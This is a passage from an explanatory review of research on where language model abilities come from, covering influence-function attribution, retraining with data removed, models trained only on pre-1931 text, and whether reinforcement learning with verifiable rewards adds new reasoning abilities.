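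The documents support this interpretation. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a method for calculating a slope. The same was true for 16 of the problems with the smaller model. The team found 20 such documents by hand, of which seven were computer programs and 13 gave the formula, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the whole corpus.

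Answers to reasoning questions also depended less on any single document, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on documents showing how to do a kind of problem, rather than retrieving an answer.

The main objection is that Ruis and colleagues searched only a small sample of the corpus, which might have missed rare documents containing the exact worked problems the models relied on. They think this unlikely for sums with small numbers, especially since the sample did contain many of the steps and these had little influence. Their account fits less well with a result from the larger model, where the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. Reasoning from a broad set of documents should spread the influence more thinly. They say this result could be noise, or could arise because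 a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it.

They also tested whether the scores predicted real effects by removing documents from a set used to fine-tune the smaller model and training it again. Accuracy fell more when they removed influential documents than when they removed random ones. This is good evidence for the method, but it concerns fine-tuning, and nobody repeated the pretraining.

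### Does a document that states a fact teach it?

Chang and colleagues looked more closely at facts by comparing TrackStar with BM25 on an 8-billion-weight model and its whole corpus. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and counts rare words more heavily. It was better at finding passages that stated a fact. Its top ten results included such a passage for 84.5% of 5,415 facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

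But TrackStar's passages affected the model more than BM25's did. The team trained the finished model for one step on each passage and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The average increase was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's. In a related test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

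Some of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top-ranked passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Others matched only the first name of the person in the query. A few were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded.

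The one-step test somewhat favours TrackStar, since both depend on gradients in the finished model. It also measures what the model would learn from a passage now, rather than what it learned from the passage during training. If a model learned early that Munich is in Germany, another sentence stating this will have little effect at the end. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason their method does worse on the most common facts.

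### Testing the scores by removal

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed the sentences that had it from the corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences, and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences were apparently why the first model got these items right. The team then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

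The models were small, with at most 356 million weights and 5.6 billion training tokens. Each grammar item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. Removal lowered accuracy most for words like "anymore", which normally need a negative or a question. Accuracy on these items fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It fell from 75.0% to 49.9% for reflexives like "himself", from 58.7% to 44.5% for the word order of questions like "Which girls ran?", and only from 98.1% to 91.3% for sentences like "There are few cars".

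These are the shares of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Construction | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

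K-FAC did best on all four constructions, but BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, where the distinctive words are enough to find the right sentences.

Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that the pronoun should match "the boy". Models can learn some grammar from indirect evidence, so sentences like this may be causes that the filter left in.

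For facts, the team removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences mentioned both parts for a model trained on a mixed corpus, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Random choices would have scored close to zero, so the scores are informative. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

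These results weaken half of the contrast that Ruis and colleagues drew. Facts depend less closely on particular documents than their study suggests. Of the 659 facts found in the full Wikipedia model, 398 remained after the removal. The filters may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed some facts from associations between names and places. Sindlinger and colleagues did not study mathematics, so the other half of the contrast, that reasoning draws on documents showing a procedure, remains untested by retraining from scratch.

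Their own test has a weakness too. The reduced Wikipedia model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, compared with 261 the other way round. Sindlinger and colleagues think removal sometimes helped by eliminating a competing answer. With Warsaw eliminated, for example, a model could answer Prague when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. If so, some of the 261 facts didn't depend on the removed sentences, and no attribution method could have traced them to those sentences.

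The figures in the table also benefit from having a matched wrong answer for comparison, which is rarely available when someone is trying to explain an ordinary answer. Each sentence is ranked by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect partner, which filters out whatever the pair has in common. Without this subtraction, the ranking is much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore".

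### Why the formula can mislead

In the example with four numbers, the average penalty is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that training reaches. A neural network's penalty is non-convex, with many low points, flat stretches and directions that curve downwards. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches any of the low points. As a result, the inverse Hessian may not exist or may give meaningless answers.

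Researchers get round this by substituting a better-behaved matrix and adding a small constant, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, it then estimates how the finished model would change if it trained slightly more on a document while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, citing the 2022 work on grokking. An influence function might therefore fail to show how a network moved from memorised sums to a general method, the kind of change that matters most for the process test.

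Retraining is also noisy. Two models trained on identical data will differ if their weights start from different random values or the documents come in a different order. The effect of one document may be much smaller than this variation, so even a real leave-one-out experiment could produce a different result each time. Averaging over many runs would help, but would take many times the compute.

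A harder problem is that documents act in groups. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all 50 would erase it. Adding up the individual scores doesn't solve this, because a group's effect isn't the sum of its members' effects. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 attempt to make a small model less toxic by removing the documents with the highest influence on toxic text. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Scoring individual tokens instead, and discouraging the model from learning the toxic ones, reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

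Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects the scores. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC recovered the right document 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered 45% of those documents. Another gradient method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions made both methods worse.

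A well-learned fact is hard to trace partly because the words that state it add little to the gradient. The gradient for each token contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When *p* is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the rest of the document determines most of the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one experiment with 50 documents per fact, recovery by a simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100%.

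In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. There was little agreement between methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity and shared words about which documents mattered.

How researchers specify the behaviour also matters. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring documents against one example answer favours those with similar wording. They instead measured each document's influence on a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples from the fine-tuning data and retraining reduced the trait more than removing the examples selected by ordinary influence functions.

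### When the trace is diffuse

If the best available method finds that thousands of documents each contributed slightly to a capacity, the model may still have inherited it rather than worked it out for itself, because people may have written the same thing down thousands of times. The slope formula is in many textbooks and programs, and a model that learned it from all of them inherited it just as much as a pupil who learned it from one. The habit of saying "big red ball" would leave an even more diffuse trace, because almost any English text could contribute to it.

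Influence on the clock network from the grokking experiments would also be spread across many training examples, because no single sum was essential, yet the network found the circular method by itself. So the number of influential documents doesn't show whether a capacity was inherited or individually learned. That depends on whether the documents contain the method, and someone has to read them to find out. For slopes, Ruis and colleagues read the influential documents and found the formula, which makes inheritance the better explanation there. They don't report a comparable search for documents that teach subtraction or multiplication, although many of the influential ones contained similar sums.

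A concentrated trace is easier to interpret if the document states the answer and the model fails when that document is removed from the training data. Even then, the finding may not extend beyond that answer to a broader capacity. A model could have memorised one product from a multiplication table and still be able to calculate others.

Attribution to the pretraining corpus also can't detect what a model gained from practice. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. scored only pretraining documents, although the answers they studied came from models with further training. If a model became reliable at algebra by practicing on problems whose answers were checked automatically, the documents it learned algebra from might still rank highest, and the practice would not appear in the ranking.

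Influence scores are therefore most useful for suggesting which texts to investigate. To find out whether a model would have a capacity without a certain body of text, a developer has to remove all of that text from the training data and train again.

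## What can a model do when the relevant texts are left out of training?

Removing texts and training again is the closest anyone can get to an island test for a language model. Developers choose what goes into the corpus, and they can run the test without harming a child. The parallel isn't exact, because a child alone on an island would have no teachers but would still have a brain, a body and objects to handle. A language model with no text has only random weights, so experimenters keep most of the corpus and withhold one part, such as a subject, a kind of sentence, or all text from after a certain date.

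### Grammar without the examples

In 2024 Abhinav Patil and colleagues removed the direct examples of 15 English grammar patterns from a Wikipedia corpus, one pattern at a time. They trained small models on each filtered version and tested whether the models still preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones. The models generally did only modestly worse after the removals. In the same year Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", a rare pattern in which "a" goes with a plural noun, and argued that models learn it from more common, related phrases such as "a few days".

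The models must therefore have learned from sentences that don't contain the pattern. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences, using the same 15 patterns and the same corpus of 2.4 million sentences. They computed influence scores, which estimate how much each training sentence supports a model's preference for the correct form. For each pattern, they set aside the direct examples, took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and trained a new model without them. For comparison, they trained another model without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

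Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns, in each of five models that started from different random weights. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3.

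One test item offers "themselves" and "itself" as endings for "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate". The influential sentences for this pattern include "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". That sentence shows "themselves" referring back to a plural subject, but it has no clause between the subject and the verb like the one about selling couches, which makes the test item hard. Across the patterns where the team could measure this, the relevant pieces of structure were a median of 4.7 times as common in the influential sentences as in the random ones.

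In some cases the "indirect" evidence is very similar to direct evidence. For matching "this" and "these" to their nouns, the filter removed only examples that used nouns from the test, so a sentence about competing with "those products" stayed in the corpus and counted as indirect. A model that passes after this kind of removal has extended a familiar pattern to new nouns, which is useful but much less surprising than working out the pattern from scratch. The filters were also written by hand, and Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample of the remaining sentences for direct examples the filters had missed.

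The largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned. On one type of question they scored 31% before any removal, where guessing would give 50%. Changes in such scores may reflect the test sentences more than the models' grasp of grammar. Sentences like "Only Bill would ever complain", where "only" permits "ever", were an exception. The models scored 82% on these, but removing the indirect evidence lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

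In other studies, models have done worse. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miyu Oba and colleagues that found only weak generalisation from indirect evidence, and several others in which models failed on particular constructions. Accuracy on "anymore" also fell close to chance after the removals by Sindlinger and colleagues. How well a model does without direct examples seems to depend on how much of the pattern appears elsewhere in the language.

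When models succeed, the pattern is like a latent solution, because the learner can reach it without an example sentence to copy. But it would be odd to say the model invented the pattern, since English speakers already had the grammar and left traces of it throughout their writing. Under the source test, the pattern is therefore still inherited.

### Facts without their sentences

Facts should be harder to recover, because the remaining text gives little indication of where a particular person died. When a developer retrains a model without a certain article, the model loses some of the article's facts but not others. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) calls the lost facts "unique facts" and the others "inferred facts", which the retrained model can still predict from general knowledge or from the next closest article.

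Retraining a model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated only part of the training. They took a saved copy of a partly trained model, edited the next batch of documents, and ran that stretch of training again. For example, to test how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, they could edit the documents in the batch that mentioned both Paris and France. They concluded that existing ways of finding the relevant documents don't fully explain what a model learns. Their method may be part of the reason, because the saved copy had already trained on all the earlier batches and may have partly learned the fact from them.

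In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small English model and trained it further on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, which has a different script and almost no vocabulary in common with English. They removed 500 facts from the Persian text in increasingly drastic ways. If the model could still give one of these facts in Persian, it had either carried the fact over from English, learned it from Persian sentences the filter had missed, or guessed.

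The mildest filter removed sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Albert Einstein and physics. This took out only 0.61% of the Persian tokens, and the model could still learn the facts from the rest. A stricter filter removed every sentence that mentioned Einstein. After that, the model did not know in Persian most of the facts it knew in English.

The team also varied how easy the answers were to guess. One question asked where Einstein died (Princeton). If the wrong options are random places, a model may answer correctly from a vague association between his name and a part of the world, but if they include Berlin, it needs to know the fact. Performance was much lower with the harder options, so models in studies like this are probably guessing some of the facts that seem to survive removal.

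This helps explain the earlier result from Sindlinger and colleagues, whose Wikipedia model kept more than half of its facts after the removal. Their filter left in some mentions of the subject. Oji and colleagues' result suggests that a model's knowledge of a fact depends heavily on text about the fact's subject, though not on any one sentence.

Filtering a whole subject out of training can remove a model's knowledge of it without removing the ability to use that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of its models' pretraining data. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt.

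### A model that stops in 1930

To test a larger capacity by filtering, researchers have to decide which texts are relevant to it. Using a cutoff date avoids that decision. If a model trains only on text from before 1931, its corpus should contain nothing about digital computers, antibiotics or the Second World War. Researchers call such models vintage language models.

One of the largest models trained on historical text is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court judgments from before 1931. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

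The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers left out questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and simple work with numbers, so neither ability depends much on anything written since 1930.

The ranking can also reverse. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions set between 1831 and 1930, with answers from diaries, textbooks, trial records and other sources of the time. When models were scored on which of several answers they gave the highest probability, talkie was right on 44% of the knowledge and inference questions and its twin on 34%. On passages with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie scored 39.5% and the twin 18.2%. Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times as large, scored only 10.8% on those passages.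 But commercial models did much better than the vintage ones when models had to write their own answers.

### Python for a reader from 1930

One experiment with talkie tested programming in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after the model's cutoff. Levine and colleagues gave models of several sizes a standard set of Python problems, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

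The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though the larger vintage models solved more than the smaller ones. All the correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The best solution was a decoder for a function in the prompt that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model copied the encoder and changed the plus sign to a minus sign.

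Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because changing a plus to a minus is one of the few small edits that leave a working program, and a model with 100 attempts has a fair chance of making that change by luck. If the model did know what it was doing, it had inherited both parts of the solution. Shift ciphers and the use of subtraction to undo addition were familiar long before 1930, and the notation was in the prompt. But the model had inherited no text that put these together, so connecting them would be a small step of its own.

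A modern model's success on the same problem would show much less, because the problem and its solution are widely available on the web. The main attraction of vintage models is that they can't have memorised answers published after their cutoff date, provided no later text leaked into the training data.

### Leaks from the future

The later texts were not completely excluded. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can also state a few facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to detect anachronisms, but editors add modern introductions and footnotes to old books, and library catalogues contain wrong dates.

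In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks to their source. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913, but it had also learned about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both leaks came from periodicals that began before 1913 and continued after it. The catalogue gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the filter.

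To see how common this is, Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. For events after a model's cutoff, at most 0.9% of answers gave correct details, and at most 0.1% also gave the correct year. These low figures are only limited evidence that later texts were left out of training, because TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers for at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. A model that recalls so little of the text it was certainly trained on could also have been trained on a good deal of text about later events without this showing in its answers.

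Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in listicles, a habit it can't have learned from sources such as an 1859 etiquette manual.

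Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its training examples uses only words from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the instructions paired with the first thousand answers. Avoiding modern help altogether is difficult because there are no examples from before 1913 of how a chatbot should behave.

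### Physics puzzles for a pre-1900 model

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla has tried something similar on a small scale. Hla's model GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights, was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts and worked examples. It then went through reinforcement learning in which it had to reason about why 19th-century physics can't explain certain experimental results. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, these include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and radioactive decay.

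Version 6 scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. According to the model card, users may have to adjust the settings to get good results and should expect the model to do well only on physics.

The score can reflect hints from later physics, so it isn't the rate at which a physicist with only 19th-century knowledge would discover quantum theory. Physicists had observed the photoelectric effect and radioactivity before 1900, so the pretraining text could include these puzzles but should lack their solutions. But rewarding a good explanation of the photoelectric effect requires some standard for what a good explanation is, and that standard has to come from whoever designed the reward or from the model that applies it. Over many attempts, such rewards can steer the model towards the 20th-century answer. The choice of puzzles also helps the model,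 because physicists in 1900 didn't have a list of the anomalies that would turn out to matter.

GPT-1900's answers may also draw on modern text. Luo and colleagues, who compared TypewriterLM with the general chat version of GPT-1900, report that modern models freely wrote the answers used in that version's instruction training. This doesn't show that the physics version was trained on text about quanta, but it makes it hard to attribute a good answer to 19th-century text and the model's own reasoning alone.

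### Can a language model discover zero?

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) avoided most of these problems by studying a much smaller discovery. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and left out every sum in which zero was one of the numbers or the whole answer. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20. They then tested the models on problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

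Zeng and colleagues tested whether general language helps a model learn numbers, as some psychologists think it helps children. They pretrained a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text with the digits and arithmetic symbols removed. They turned most numbers into words so that they wouldn't have to discard every page containing a number. Another model of the same size had no pretraining.

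Without examples involving zero, neither model generalised to it, however long the training went on. When 64 of the 10,000 sums involved zero, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The model without pretraining needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Language therefore helped the model learn about zero from others' examples, but did not enable it to work out zero without them.

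When the researchers also held out other digits, the pretrained model did best with those in the middle of the range and worst with zero and nine. In base-8 arithmetic, the hardest digits were zero and seven. The researchers suggest that the model can place a missing 4 or 5 between its neighbours but has trouble at the ends, where it would have to extrapolate.

But the experiment probably doesn't test for the *concept* of zero. The web text still contained words for absence, and probably the word "zero" too, so the pretrained model may have had something like the idea and failed to connect it to an unfamiliar symbol. Zeng and colleagues also tested two open models with a billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, both already trained on plenty of ordinary arithmetic. They gave these models new symbols for the digits and trained them on the same sums without zero. Both failed, although zero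 was certainly in their original training data, so failing the test doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

Human history also suggests that zero is hard to invent. Zeng and colleagues date its origins to Babylonia around 1800 BC and its first formal definition to the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta in AD 628. A child alone on an island who could count well would probably fail this test too. If so, zero is culturally inherited, like the spear-thrower and the sonnet.

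### Why failures are hard to read

A vintage model may fail at a task because it wasn't trained on the texts that would have taught it, or because it is a weak model in general. The largest vintage models were trained on very little text by current standards. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 58 times as many tokens as talkie was trained on, and nearly 280 times as many as TypewriterLM's corpus contains.

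Much of the text these models are trained on contains errors, because everything from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City appears as the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or about 70% after simple automatic cleaning. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it is built on modern language models and sometimes inserts modern facts.

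The tests can also be unfair to models trained on older text. Luo and colleagues took a standard test of common sense, kept the questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite many of them in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. The modern model's lead shrank from 30 points to 14, which suggests that style accounted for about half of the original gap.

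A model may also have learned things that it can't produce on request. On Luo and colleagues' questions about events in the two centuries before the cutoff, the base version of talkie gave a fully correct answer 2.9% of the time and the chat version 34.5%. The conversational training drew on period reference books and may have added some facts, but probably not enough to explain the difference. More likely, it taught the model to answer questions. Testing only the base version would have badly underestimated what the model had learned from its corpus.

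Size should be the easiest limit to remove. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight talkie among the largest models of its kind. Other projects are extending the method to new languages instead. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese.

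A larger model would make failures more informative, but it wouldn't settle what caused them. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff. Talkie's twin has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but its training text is cleaner and covers different subjects. A series of models with staggered cutoffs would come closer to isolating the cutoff's effect. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions several such series, including Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If one model lacks an ability that the next one has, and both are the same size and were trained on equally bad scans, the most likely explanation is the text from the years in between.

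## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out inherited ones?

Vintage models learn mainly from fixed text. Most current models also learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which they practise on problems whose answers a program can check. This often raises their scores in mathematics and programming steeply, but researchers disagree about why. Practice may teach a model something the corpus didn't, in which case part of the ability is individually learned, or it may only help the model use what it learned from the corpus more reliably.

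### How a reward changes a model

Training repeats the same few steps for thousands of problems:

1. The training program gives the model a problem and samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16. The answers differ because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25.
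4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and the tokens in answers with negative scores less likely.

This is a simplified description of GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below. The full version also rescales the scores and limits the size of each adjustment.

The reward applies to the whole answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward given only at the end makes it hard to work out which steps deserve credit. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training makes those steps more likely too.

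If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every score is 0 and the weights don't change. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore call the sceptical view of reward training understandable in *RL Grokking Recipe*, because the method can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, about 28% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, but if its chance is one in 10,000, only about one group in 600 does.

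The best-known demonstration of the method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company applied reward training directly to a base model, without worked examples. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and sometimes to rethink a problem midway, which the developers called an "aha moment". Nobody had programmed it to do this, but people often check and correct themselves in writing, so the model may have picked up the habit from the corpus and learned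 from the rewards only that it was useful.

### Counting attempts

Researchers try to separate these possibilities by giving the base model more chances. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer has a chance *p* of being correct, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The score on a test is the average over its problems.

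Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reward training, it has a 60% chance of solving each of four fifths of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 32 | 48% | 80% |
| 128 | 92% | 80% |

With one attempt, the trained model does 24 times as well as the base model. With 80 or more attempts, the base model solves more problems, because it has some chance of solving every one.

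Practice can take away the ability to solve some problems, in this case a fifth of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that training maximises the average reward over all problems, so it can make a model nearly certain to solve most of them while its chances on others shrink.

### The case that the ability was already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves of this shape in real models. They compared open models of up to 32 billion weights with their reward-trained versions on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base versions overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at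 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 kept falling.

A model that makes enough attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved on a test of school mathematics, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. The results looked the same for programming, where guessing is much less likely to succeed because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

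Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. They checked only two problems, and found that the base model gave those solutions about as much probability as its own most typical answers. They conclude that reward training, as developers then practised it, brought out solutions that the base model could already produce.

Distillation, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. A 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. So training on a stronger model's solutions added abilities that reinforcement learning alone didn't, much as the chimpanzees failed to open the puzzle box until they had a companion to watch.

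In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, which solved all 29 at least once. The problems weren't very hard for the original model, since each sampled answer had an average 23.5% chance of being correct. It had failed originally because the team took only its most probable answer. The result shows that this training run mostly made the model more consistent, but it is little evidence about problems that are really difficult for a base model.

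Some of the early improvement came from learning to format answers rather than from better mathematics, because the check accepted only answers written in a particular format. When Du and colleagues also counted correct answers in the wrong format, the gain from a short training run was much smaller. They then found internal features that training had strengthened, most of them related to layout and the start of new steps. Boosting these features in the untrained model raised its score under the original check from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. They also cite work by Shao and colleagues in which accuracy improved with spurious rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already.

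### Starting with "Okay"

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got a similar improvement without any training. They wrote the first two tokens of the answer and let the base model continue. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the reward-trained version. Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%. In the team's experiments, reward training raised the probability of these same openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

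The team then traced the effect of "Okay" to the training data. Olmo's developers had ended its pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which used selected material that included worked reasoning written by other models. "Okay" opened 83% of those documents. The team replaced "Okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this material and repeated the mid-training. Given the opening "Chicken", a model trained on the unedited material had scored 2.4%, and on one problem it had made up a question about chicken nuggets instead of answering. The model trained on the edited material scored 37.2% with the same opening.

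This is unusually good evidence of inheritance, because the behaviour changed when the team changed the documents. But some of what Olmo inherited came from other models, and some of those models had probably had reward training. So a habit that the base model seems to have inherited may be one that another model first learned through practice.

The opening matters less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-weight model on 120 AIME problems, where reward training had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the untrained model start with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The team then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised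 accuracy to 18.4%, or 90% of the gain.

The benefit depended on using the trained model's choices. Using the untrained model's own first choice at those positions gave only 14.7%, and inserting words like "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't reproduce the benefit either. In this model, reward training seems to have changed a small number of decisions about where the solution goes next and left most of the writing as it was. The untrained model could carry out those decisions once the trained model had made them, so it already had most of the necessary skills but didn't reliably choose when to use them.

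### Solving what the base model couldn't

If reward training only brought out existing abilities, it would never help with problems that the base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Sun and colleagues looked for a counterexample in Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created a small programming language based on the game and wrote new puzzles for it, so no corpus could contain a solution.

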